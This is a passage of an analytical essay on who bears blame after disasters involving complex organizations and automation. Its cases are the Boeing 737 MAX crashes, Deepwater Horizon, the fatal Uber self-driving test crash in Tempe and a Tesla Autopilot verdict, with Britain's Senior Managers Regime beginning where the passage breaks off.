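Others besides Boeing contributed to the Lion Air crash. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, and a mechanic in Bali fitted it the day before the crash. The crew that flew the plane that evening regained control by cutting power to the stabilizer, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log. An alert that should have shown the two sensors disagreeing did not work on most MAXs. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. Some early accounts blamed the pilots, who were a convenient target even though they had never heard of MCAS. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who, like these pilots, are blamed for systems they barely control.

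Boeing's bulletin to airlines on 6 November 2018 about false sensor readings did not mention MCAS, and neither did an FAA directive the next day. Boeing did not describe the software to airlines until 10 November. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, trusting that pilots who knew the procedure would cope.

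Ignorance is therefore a much weaker excuse for the second crash. By then, senior people at Boeing and the FAA knew that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. They could still argue that warning pilots was a reasonable precaution, but they were relying on pilots to react quickly when one crew had just failed to do so. Nobody has faced criminal charges over the decision to keep flying.

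### What happened to the company and its chief executive

Boeing's board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a civil complaint that he had misled investors after the crashes about the plane's safety, without admitting or denying the allegation. Neither his removal nor the settlement established what he should have known about the design.

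In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge later if the company paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. According to Reuters (2022), the department said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

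The agreement had almost expired when a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly because of its diversity provisions. As Fortune (2025) recounts, this gave Boeing a chance to renegotiate, and by May 2025 the department had dropped both the plea and the charge in return for another $1.1 billion. According to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case*, $444.5 million of this was for the victims' families and $243.6 million was a fine. Boeing would spend the remaining $455 million or so on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes. It could also choose its own compliance consultant, although the families wanted an independent monitor.

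O'Connor agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the "necessary accountability", but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he thought the law left him no choice. The Texas Lawbook quotes him calling the government's worries about losing at trial "unserious", since prosecutors had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled against the families on 31 March 2026.

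Boeing paid, so there was no gap in liability. The families wanted accountability in the narrower sense of having someone from the company explain under oath what had happened, which a trial could have provided.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

Forkner is the only person prosecutors have charged over the MAX. They accused him of wire fraud, alleging that he deceived the FAA to get money from Boeing's airline customers. According to *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* (Koenig, 2022), prosecutors argued that he misled the agency about how much training pilots needed, saving Boeing tens of millions of dollars in penalties it would have owed to airlines.

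His March 2016 request was poor evidence of fraud, since he may not have known about the redesign. Prosecutors relied on his later conduct. In November 2016 he saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the FAA, and in January 2017 he asked the agency to remove MCAS from another training document.

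His lawyers said the message was about a simulator that was not working properly. Their main defence, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*, was that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the software changes. The lawyers also called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame. In March 2022, on the fourth day of the trial, the jury acquitted him on all four counts after less than two hours of deliberation (Courthouse News says less than one). One juror told Flying that it looked more like a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

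The acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove that Forkner had knowingly set out to defraud anyone. He may still have been careless. Someone who suspects that he has misinformed a regulator should find out whether he has and correct any error, even if the simulator may be at fault. The verdict also does not clear anyone else at Boeing, since the jury did not have to decide who should have added a second sensor.

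Boeing had confessed to a conspiracy carried out by two technical pilots, but prosecutors charged only one of them, Forkner, and the jury acquitted him. Boeing confessed as part of a bargain, while prosecutors had to prove their case against Forkner beyond reasonable doubt. That difference alone could explain the two outcomes, even though together they look like a responsibility gap.

Was he a scapegoat? In AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer who had worked on the MAX, says that Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but was still a scapegoat. This makes sense, because a person can deserve some blame and still be carrying other people's. Forkner didn't design MCAS or make its safety assessment. If he misled the FAA, he may have cost pilots useful training, but even that is uncertain, because the Ethiopian crew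 crashed four months after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. (A written warning is, admittedly, much less than practice in a simulator.)

Prosecutors had a practical reason to choose Forkner. Fraud requires a deception, and he dealt with the FAA on training and left written messages about it. The people who misjudged the sensor had mostly made good-faith mistakes, which are much harder to prosecute.

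Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognized an official emissions test, cut pollution while the test lasted, and let the cars emit far more on the road. In 2017, American courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. In 2023, a Munich court convicted Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, after he confessed to letting cars stay on sale when he should have known about the cheating. In 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four more former managers and engineers. Responsibility was easier to trace than at Boeing mainly because the software had no legitimate purpose. Anyone who understood it knew it was there to cheat, so prosecutors could work upwards by asking who had known, and insiders who confessed could help them. MCAS was supposed to make a plane easier to fly, so knowing about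 it, or even approving it, was no evidence of a crime.

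## Deepwater Horizon: responsibility for how an organization is designed

Most of the decisions behind the Deepwater Horizon disaster also had a legitimate purpose. On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico rose a mile through the sea to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil then spilled into the Gulf. BP had designed the well and directed the work. Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton pumped in the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well.

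*The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (2011) is the most useful account of what the three companies did. It is a chapter of the report that President Obama ordered from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill.

### Three companies and one well

Drillers hold down oil and gas with a column of heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, gas enters the well, and if it is too heavy, it cracks the surrounding rock. On 9 April the rock near the bottom of the Macondo well cracked and mud leaked away. The crew plugged the cracks and BP stopped drilling early, but afterward its engineers worried mainly about cracking the rock again.

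They therefore planned the cement job to put as little pressure on the rock as possible. The crew circulated about 350 barrels of mud beforehand, although fully cleaning the well would have taken 2,760. They pumped the cement slowly and used only enough to reach half as far above the oil as BP's guidelines required. Halliburton also lightened the cement with nitrogen bubbles. Each choice protected the rock but added its own risk of a bad seal.

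Cement flows evenly around a steel pipe only if the pipe hangs in the middle of the hole, and devices called centralizers keep it there. BP had six centralizers. Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer, ran simulations that showed six were too few, so Gregory Walz of BP got a senior manager's permission to fly 15 more to the rig. John Guide, BP's wells team leader, objected that the additional centralizers were the wrong type, might come loose and would take ten hours to install, and BP used only six. Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, thought more would have been better but wrote to a colleague, "who cares, it's done, end of story". Nobody told Halliburton, which found out when one of its staff overheard a conversation on the rig. The commission could not establish whether the missing centralizers contributed to the blowout.

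Two laboratory tests in February and one in April showed that Halliburton's foamed cement was unstable. Halliburton's staff then doubled the preparation time and got an arguably acceptable result, possibly after the cement was already in the well. Halliburton had sent BP one of the February results without comment, and there is no evidence that anyone at BP looked at it.

On the morning of 20 April, BP sent home a team that was waiting to examine the cement with instruments. The only direct check left was the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure in the well and watches whether it rises again. It rose three times, the last time to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor who died that night, reportedly attributed this to a "bladder effect", meaning that mud was pressing on a rubber seal. The crew repeated the test on a second pipe and saw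 no flow, but the pressure on the first pipe was still 1,400. At 8 p.m., after consulting the crew, BP's supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, accepted the well as sound. According to the commission, the reading on the first pipe could only have meant a leak.

The crew then began replacing heavy mud with seawater before setting a second cement plug, so the bad cement was the only barrier left in the well. They missed signs of rising gas for most of an hour, and the emergency valves on the seabed failed to close the well. Transocean had narrowly escaped a very similar accident in the North Sea four months earlier and had written a warning about it, but the warning never reached the Deepwater Horizon.

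### Nobody added up the risks

The commission listed nine decisions that raised the risk of a blowout. Each had a safer alternative, and in seven cases the companies saved time by not choosing it. The commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly accepted more danger to save money. Thompson, who used the spill to develop his idea of design responsibility, writes that the pressure to save time and money evidently outweighed safety, which the commission's list suggests but does not prove.

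The commission also found no sign that BP's engineers had formally analysed how the risks to the cement combined. If six shortcuts each have an independent 5 percent chance of ruining the seal, anyone who looks at just one can reasonably say that it will probably be fine. But the chance that at least one ruins the seal is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The risks at Macondo were probably not independent, since poor cleaning and too few centralizers can both leave mud where the cement should be.

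BP had a review process for changes to a well's design, but it did not normally cover changes to procedures in the last weeks of drilling. The plan for closing Macondo went through four versions in eight days, and the supervisors on the rig first saw the final version on the morning of the blowout. Guide, Walz and Cocales can each fairly be asked about the decisions they made or accepted, but apparently nobody was responsible for weighing all the decisions together. Whoever left those late changes out of the review process made a different kind of mistake from Guide's, and the commission did not identify that person.

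### A regulator with two jobs

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced the safety rules. The law required it to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil while also protecting people and the environment. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that demand for revenue and pressure for quick permits had often pushed the agency towards development. Under several administrations, MMS had tried to adopt a rule requiring companies to have a documented system for managing their own and their contractors' risks. The industry opposed the rule, and the government adopted it only in September 2010.

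Four days before the blowout, BP asked to set a cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, although the rules normally allowed no more than 1,000. An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. He could have asked whether the deeper plug was as safe as the rules required, but the agency had given him little training or guidance for judging that. The commission did not blame MMS alone, because Congress and several administrations had failed to support stronger regulation.

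Thompson thinks MMS officials may be as responsible as many people at BP. Some of them had received favours from the industry and expected jobs in it. But he argues that even honest officials would probably have neglected safety, because the agency that regulated safety also had to encourage drilling.

### Two supervisors in court

In 2012 prosecutors charged Kaluza and Vidrine with 22 counts of manslaughter each, two for every man who died. Courts threw out half of these because the two men's duties were not part of running the rig as a ship (Cavaliere, 2016, *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*). Prosecutors dropped the other half in December 2015, leaving a single misdemeanour charge of water pollution. Vidrine pleaded guilty and got ten months' probation (Associated Press, 2016). His plea deal also called for 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution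 (Insurance Journal, 2016).

Kaluza went to trial in February 2016. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal jury finds engineer not guilty in BP oil spill case*, his lawyer told the jury that Kaluza's watch had ended and that he was not the one who misread the test, and other rig workers supported this. The defence also argued that he was filling in and had deferred to the more experienced Vidrine, according to Splash247. The jury acquitted him in under two hours.

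Deferring to a colleague is a weak excuse for a supervisor who has seen the pressure rise three times. It is stronger in Kaluza's case because he was on his first stint on this rig, BP had given him no written procedure for the test, and it had apparently not told him about many of the problems with the cement. Prosecutors charged four BP employees over the disaster. Two were the men closest to the last mistake, and the other two, David Rainey and Kurt Mix, faced charges about their conduct after the blowout. BP staff on shore made six of the nine decisions on the commission's list, but none of the four faced trial for those six. BP itself pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2013.

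### Blame first, then design

Thompson's later proposal starts from this kind of result. He wants investigators to use his causal and volitional criteria to pursue individuals as far as the evidence allows, but he expects the harm to exceed the sum of their faults. For example, Guide might deserve a reprimand for choosing six centralizers, but he would deserve the same reprimand if the well had held.

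Thompson then asks who was responsible for the structure in which they worked. People who knew that it was defective and could have changed it are responsible for failing to do so, and he thinks their responsibility can extend even to large-scale harm. But the problem of many hands recurs here, because an organization's structure results from many decisions over many years. Some of its designers have left, some knew about the defects but had no power to fix them, and some could have fixed them but did not know about them.

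Thompson therefore turns to forward-looking responsibility. After a disaster, he argues, somebody should appoint named people or groups to monitor the organization's structure and to correct it or recommend corrections. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many hands contribute to the next disaster. At BP, such a person would have checked whether the company's reviews caught dangerous changes, rather than approving each well. Examining the last weeks of almost any well would have shown that the reviews could not catch them. Thompson insists on new offices for this work because a duty added to an existing manager's job is easy to neglect.

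One weakness of his proposal is that it lets a group be jointly responsible for an organization's structure. A committee of twelve can make the same excuses as the organization did. The proposal works best when one person has to answer for the committee's work.

### What a no-fault inquiry loses

Thompson criticizes the September 11 commission for holding what he calls a "no fault" theory of government, and his criticism applies to any inquiry meant to guide a redesign. The commission did report useful facts, for example that senior officials at FBI headquarters had ignored repeated warnings from field officers, but it did not explain whether the officials or the way warnings reached them was at fault.

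The commission proposed a new director of national intelligence who would be personally responsible for coordinating the agencies, but its analysis had blamed such general failures that it was unclear how the new position would address them. The director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

Thompson thinks an inquiry has to establish which office made which decision and what realistic alternatives that office had. In his view it does not have to punish anyone or even print names, although he admits that its findings will often reveal who held the office.

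The oil spill commission did better, even though it warned against blaming "one bad actor". It gave an account of the centralizers from which a designer can see what to change: Walz followed the simulations, a senior manager agreed, and Guide could reverse the decision the next day without any formal review. But the commission also attributed most of the mistakes to a "failure of management", a phrase about as unhelpful as the September 11 report's "failure of imagination", and its list of decisions often identifies the decision-maker only as "BP on Shore". The commission could not compel testimony and depended on the companies' cooperation, so it might have learned less if it had named more people.

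### Independent and knowledgeable

An overseer can fail for the same reasons that excuse other people, compulsion and ignorance. Thompson therefore requires overseers to be independent (free of undue pressure) and knowledgeable. Money is the obvious threat to independence, but a legitimate aim such as increasing the energy supply can also compete with safety. Overseers also need to know about patterns that have not yet caused any harm, and this can conflict with their independence. Thompson writes that "Knowing more may require depending more," since people mostly learn about such patterns by working in an organization for years and having friends there who talk to them.

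This is hard to avoid in offshore drilling. The people who understood deepwater wells came from the oil industry or mixed with those who did. Many companies did not normally test their cement with instruments until a later stage, so an insider might have seen nothing odd in sending the cement-testing team home from Macondo. An outsider might have questioned that decision but would not have known what a pressure reading of 1,400 psi meant.

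Thompson proposes using several overseers with different weaknesses. In *horizontal* oversight, none of them supervises another. For example, MMS was split so that one office leased the seabed and another enforced safety. Thompson would add a citizens' advisory council, like one set up in Alaska after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Following an earlier federal panel, he describes a body of 10 to 20 people, including local residents, with professional staff and nonvoting government officials.

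Such a council would not have caught the misread pressure test. But it might have read BP's spill response plan, which included measures to protect walruses, and local fishermen could have told BP that walruses do not live in the Gulf.

In *vertical* oversight, one body supervises another. Thompson's example comes from the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that gave honest but low ratings risked losing its customers. The US Senate adopted a proposal, later dropped, to have an independent board assign an agency to each new security. The bank would still have paid the agency but could no longer have shopped around for a good rating.

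### More hands, and who watches them

Thompson concedes that it is ironic to deal with the problem of many hands by adding more. He argues that the new people would work only on oversight and have no conflicting interests. This is only partly convincing. He also thinks that offshore drilling was badly supervised because several agencies shared the work and none had overall authority. Extra overseers could make that worse, especially if each assumes that another has checked. He suggests regular joint meetings and a rule about whose view prevails when the overseers disagree, and without such a rule the proposal would probably do more harm than good.

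Vertical oversight also raises the question of who oversees the overseers. Thompson would give the higher body a different, narrower job. The ratings board would have compared the agencies' past performance instead of rating the securities again. This avoids duplicated work, but someone would still have to supervise the government commission that appointed and supervised the board. This regress is less of a problem if the job gets easier at each level. Checking whether a board has kept records and followed its own rules is much easier than rating a mortgage security.

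The proposal helps least after a disaster has happened. Nobody can be blamed for Macondo under a duty created in 2011, because the office that carries the duty did not exist at the time. Thompson can still point to people who blocked earlier reforms, such as the political appointees at MMS who helped delay stronger safety rules. They made decisions about organizational design, and an inquiry could ask what they knew. If it finds that they all had good excuses, the responsibility gap over Macondo remains, though his proposal may prevent the next one.

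### The split undone

The Interior Department announced the break-up of MMS a month after the spill began, before any inquiry had reported. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* links the decision to public and political attitudes and calls it perhaps the most dramatic permanent reform to follow the disaster. The break-up lasted sixteen years, until 10 July 2026, when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that put leasing and safety enforcement back into one agency, the Marine Minerals Administration, while revenue collection stayed separate.

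The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that having two agencies duplicated management and that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. It also says that reviews traced the disaster mainly to the companies, not to how MMS was organized. This last claim is only partly right, because although the oil spill commission considered industry management the most significant failure, it also found that combining the two jobs had weakened MMS, and it thought the original split did not separate them enough. Juliette Kayyem, who helped direct the federal response to the spill, told E&E News in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that when the two jobs are combined, "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm".

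The order makes one person, the new agency's director, responsible for setting clear lines of authority for safety and for reporting on inspections within a year. But the director must also lease the seabed and advance the administration's policy of "energy dominance", so the post fails Thompson's test of independence. It is too early to know whether drilling will become more dangerous. If it does, investigators will know who combined the two jobs, because Burgum signed the order.

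## The Uber crash in Tempe: blame that falls on the operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software, was travelling at 39 mph. Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she was looking down when the car hit Herzberg.

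Vasquez is the only person a court has convicted over Herzberg's death. Although what she did wrong is fairly easy to identify, her share of the blame is much harder to judge.

### What the software detected

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's data and a video of Vasquez's face, so its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash almost second by second. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

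| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
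| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg did. Other people at Uber knew about such pedestrians, because the company used motorized dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them.

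With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car could avoid Herzberg only by braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to wait one second before braking in such an emergency while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not warn the operator when this second began, and the car travelled about 60 feet during it. By the end of that second, a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, an alert sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

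The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British centre, tested the same car model with a dummy and found that it either stopped in time or slowed down a lot. The technical obstacle was real, but Uber and Volvo had solved it by December 2018, nine months after the crash.

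### Why Vasquez was alone

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, and the other noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then moved the note-taking to a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the driver, which let the company run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that some employees saw the change as a way to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber denies that cost was a factor. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

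The second operator could notice things the first missed, and also made it awkward to pick up a phone. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs at work told Wired that they would not have done it with a colleague beside them. They had a motive to say so, but the claim is easy to believe. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, and it retrained nine of them and fired the rest.

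Those 18 were probably not the only ones. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless somebody reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The board concluded that Uber had an "inadequate safety culture" and had not done enough about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

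Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. According to Wired, he urged them to put a second operator back in each car and to run far fewer cars. They had little time to reorganize a test programme, so the email alone is weak evidence against them. The 18 phone violations are better evidence because they had built up over ten months and Uber had removed the second operator halfway through that period.

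Uber's managers therefore can't plead ignorance. They knew that operators used their phones, and they could have used the cameras to find out how often. Thompson's standard requires only that such lapses were probable, and the company already had examples.

The state of Arizona knew even less about what was happening in the cars. California had revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in December 2016 because the company refused to get a permit, and Arizona's governor publicly invited Uber to his state. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing or to explain how they would keep operators attentive.

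### One probable cause

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgment.

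Vasquez and the Uber managers who removed the second operator can all meet Thompson's causal criterion, so the board's choice to list her first is partly a judgment about duties. The board says it does not assign blame, but readers can hardly help reading its ranking as blame. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported the "probable cause" as the "main cause". The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable", which applies to Uber at least as much as to Vasquez.

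Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Fortune (2018) pointed out that this spared the company a court ruling on who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the criminal case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote back that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her one-page letter and did not mention any of Uber's managers. She sent the case back for further review and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

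A grand jury later indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber had given her a second job along with the tablet, but she had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes, so that job does not explain the crash. As in the cases of Forkner at Boeing and the rig supervisors at Macondo, prosecutors did not charge the people who had designed the work.

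### The moral crumple zone

The pilots of the 737 MAX were an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and Vasquez may be another. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to someone "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system", blaming that person more than their limited control warrants. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

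She developed the idea from two older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water drain from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had kept the reactor running.

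In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people aboard died. French investigators listed the feedback the plane gave the pilots and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up, and airlines were replacing them.

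Elish says that a moral crumple zone is "more than" a scapegoat, and the rules for certifying autopilots illustrate the difference. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. After that, only the pilot can still fail. Scapegoating usually requires someone to choose a victim, but in a moral crumple zone the division of work determines in advance who will be blamed, even if nobody intends it. Even if Uber's managers had defended Vasquez in public, she would still have been the last person who could have stopped the car.

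Not every automated machine has this effect. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police released video of Vasquez looking down.

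### Do people really blame the human more?

Elish relies on a few accidents she chose and on newspaper coverage of them. Experiments can test more directly whether people blame the machine less. In experiments published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues described imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian, and varied whether each driver was a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less.

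A machine can't deserve blame, so it might be sensible to blame it less than its operator, but this becomes a problem if the blame doesn't move to the people who made the machine. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery found that it doesn't. He asked people eligible for jury service about cases in which a machine hands control to a human shortly before something goes wrong. They put more fault on the human than on the machine, its developers or the company, even when the human had almost no chance of preventing the harm. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally between the two. The result also held when a biased algorithm helped a judge decide on bail. Teaching people about handovers seemed to reduce the bias against the human somewhat.

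Avery presents the Tempe crash as a last-second handover, which doesn't quite fit the facts. Uber had told Vasquez to watch the whole time, so people who blame her more than they would blame a surprised driver are not necessarily biased.

The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied delegation between humans in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In groups of four, the first player could choose how to divide some points or leave the choice to the second. An equal division gave everybody 5 points, and an unequal one gave the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. A player left with 1 point could then pay to punish the others. When the first player chose the unequal division, that player received most of the punishment. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unequal division, the second received most of it, although the first still gained 9 points.

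Uber similarly delegated the handling of emergencies to Vasquez. The comparison is loose, because the second player deliberately took other people's money, whereas Vasquez was careless. But the second player could easily have chosen fairly, while Uber gave Vasquez a task that people are known to do badly. That is a reason to shift less of the blame to her than the participants shifted to the second player.

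### The phone

The best objection to calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone is that she was looking at a phone. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of flight 447 were struggling to control failing machines with confusing instruments, whereas Vasquez could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen. Elish first posted her paper in 2016, two years before the crash, and in the 2019 version she still treats what Vasquez was looking at as uncertain.

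The NTSB's final report, published later that year, is much less favorable to her. Her account with a video service had streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash at 9:58. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On the same stretch of road on her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for the car to travel about a third of a mile at the speed limit. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

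Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data contradicted her. Her lawyers later said, according to NHPR, that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read messages from Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The camera could not record what she was looking at, and because she pleaded guilty, their account was never tested at trial. If their account is true, Uber's messages helped distract her, but she still wasn't watching the road.

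She had also accepted the duty to watch. She had completed three weeks of training, knew about the ban on phones, and broke it voluntarily. Complacency partly excuses her. She had driven the route 73 times, and people find it very hard to keep watching a machine that almost always works. That explains a lapse in attention better than it explains her choice to watch a television show, which began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road. But it probably explains why watching the show seemed safe to her.

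Vasquez could have braked at any moment in the last six seconds, so the first part of Elish's definition, limited control, applies only to the rest of the system. She had no say in whether the Volvo's emergency braking was on, whether the software warned her in time, or whether anyone sat beside her.

Vasquez was at fault, but that doesn't mean she should bear all the blame. If she and her managers were both careless, her carelessness doesn't excuse them, and theirs excuses her only in part.

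A calculation with invented rates makes the managers' share of the responsibility easier to see. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Suppose the software dangerously misread a pedestrian once in every 5,000 trips, and a lone operator was looking away a tenth of the time. Over 50,000 trips there would be an average of ten dangerous encounters, including one with nobody watching. Adding a second person who was also inattentive a tenth of the time, independently of the first, would reduce the average number of unwatched encounters to 0.1. Each operator is responsible for looking away, but only the company could decide to put a second person in the car. Replacing one careless operator with another would have left the average at about one.

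### A jury that divided the fault

In a later case, a jury did have to divide the fault between a distracted driver and the company that made his car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was looking for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

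In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami hearing *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

McGee had a weaker duty than Vasquez in one respect, because he was a customer, whereas Vasquez was paid to supervise a test. The jury still assigned him two thirds of the responsibility, so it evidently did not think that blaming Tesla meant excusing the driver. The percentages had to add up to 100 because the court used them to divide liability for compensation. The punitive damages were a separate judgment on Tesla's own conduct, and McGee's carelessness did not stop the jury from awarding them. No jury considered Uber's conduct in Tempe, because the company had settled and prosecutors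 had declined to charge it.

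## British banks: the Senior Managers Regime

The Miami jury divided the fault six years after the crash. British financial regulators have tried to settle part of the question of responsibility in advance, by requiring each bank to state in writing what each executive is responsible for.

The idea came out of the 2008 banking crisis, after which very few of the people who had run Britain's failed banks faced any penalty. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), a committee of both houses of Parliament, found that top bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*, the announcement of the findings, calls this an "accountability firewall". An executive could say that nobody had told him about the bad loans, or that a committee had approved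 them, and there was often no record of whose job it had been to find out.

### What the regime requires

Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

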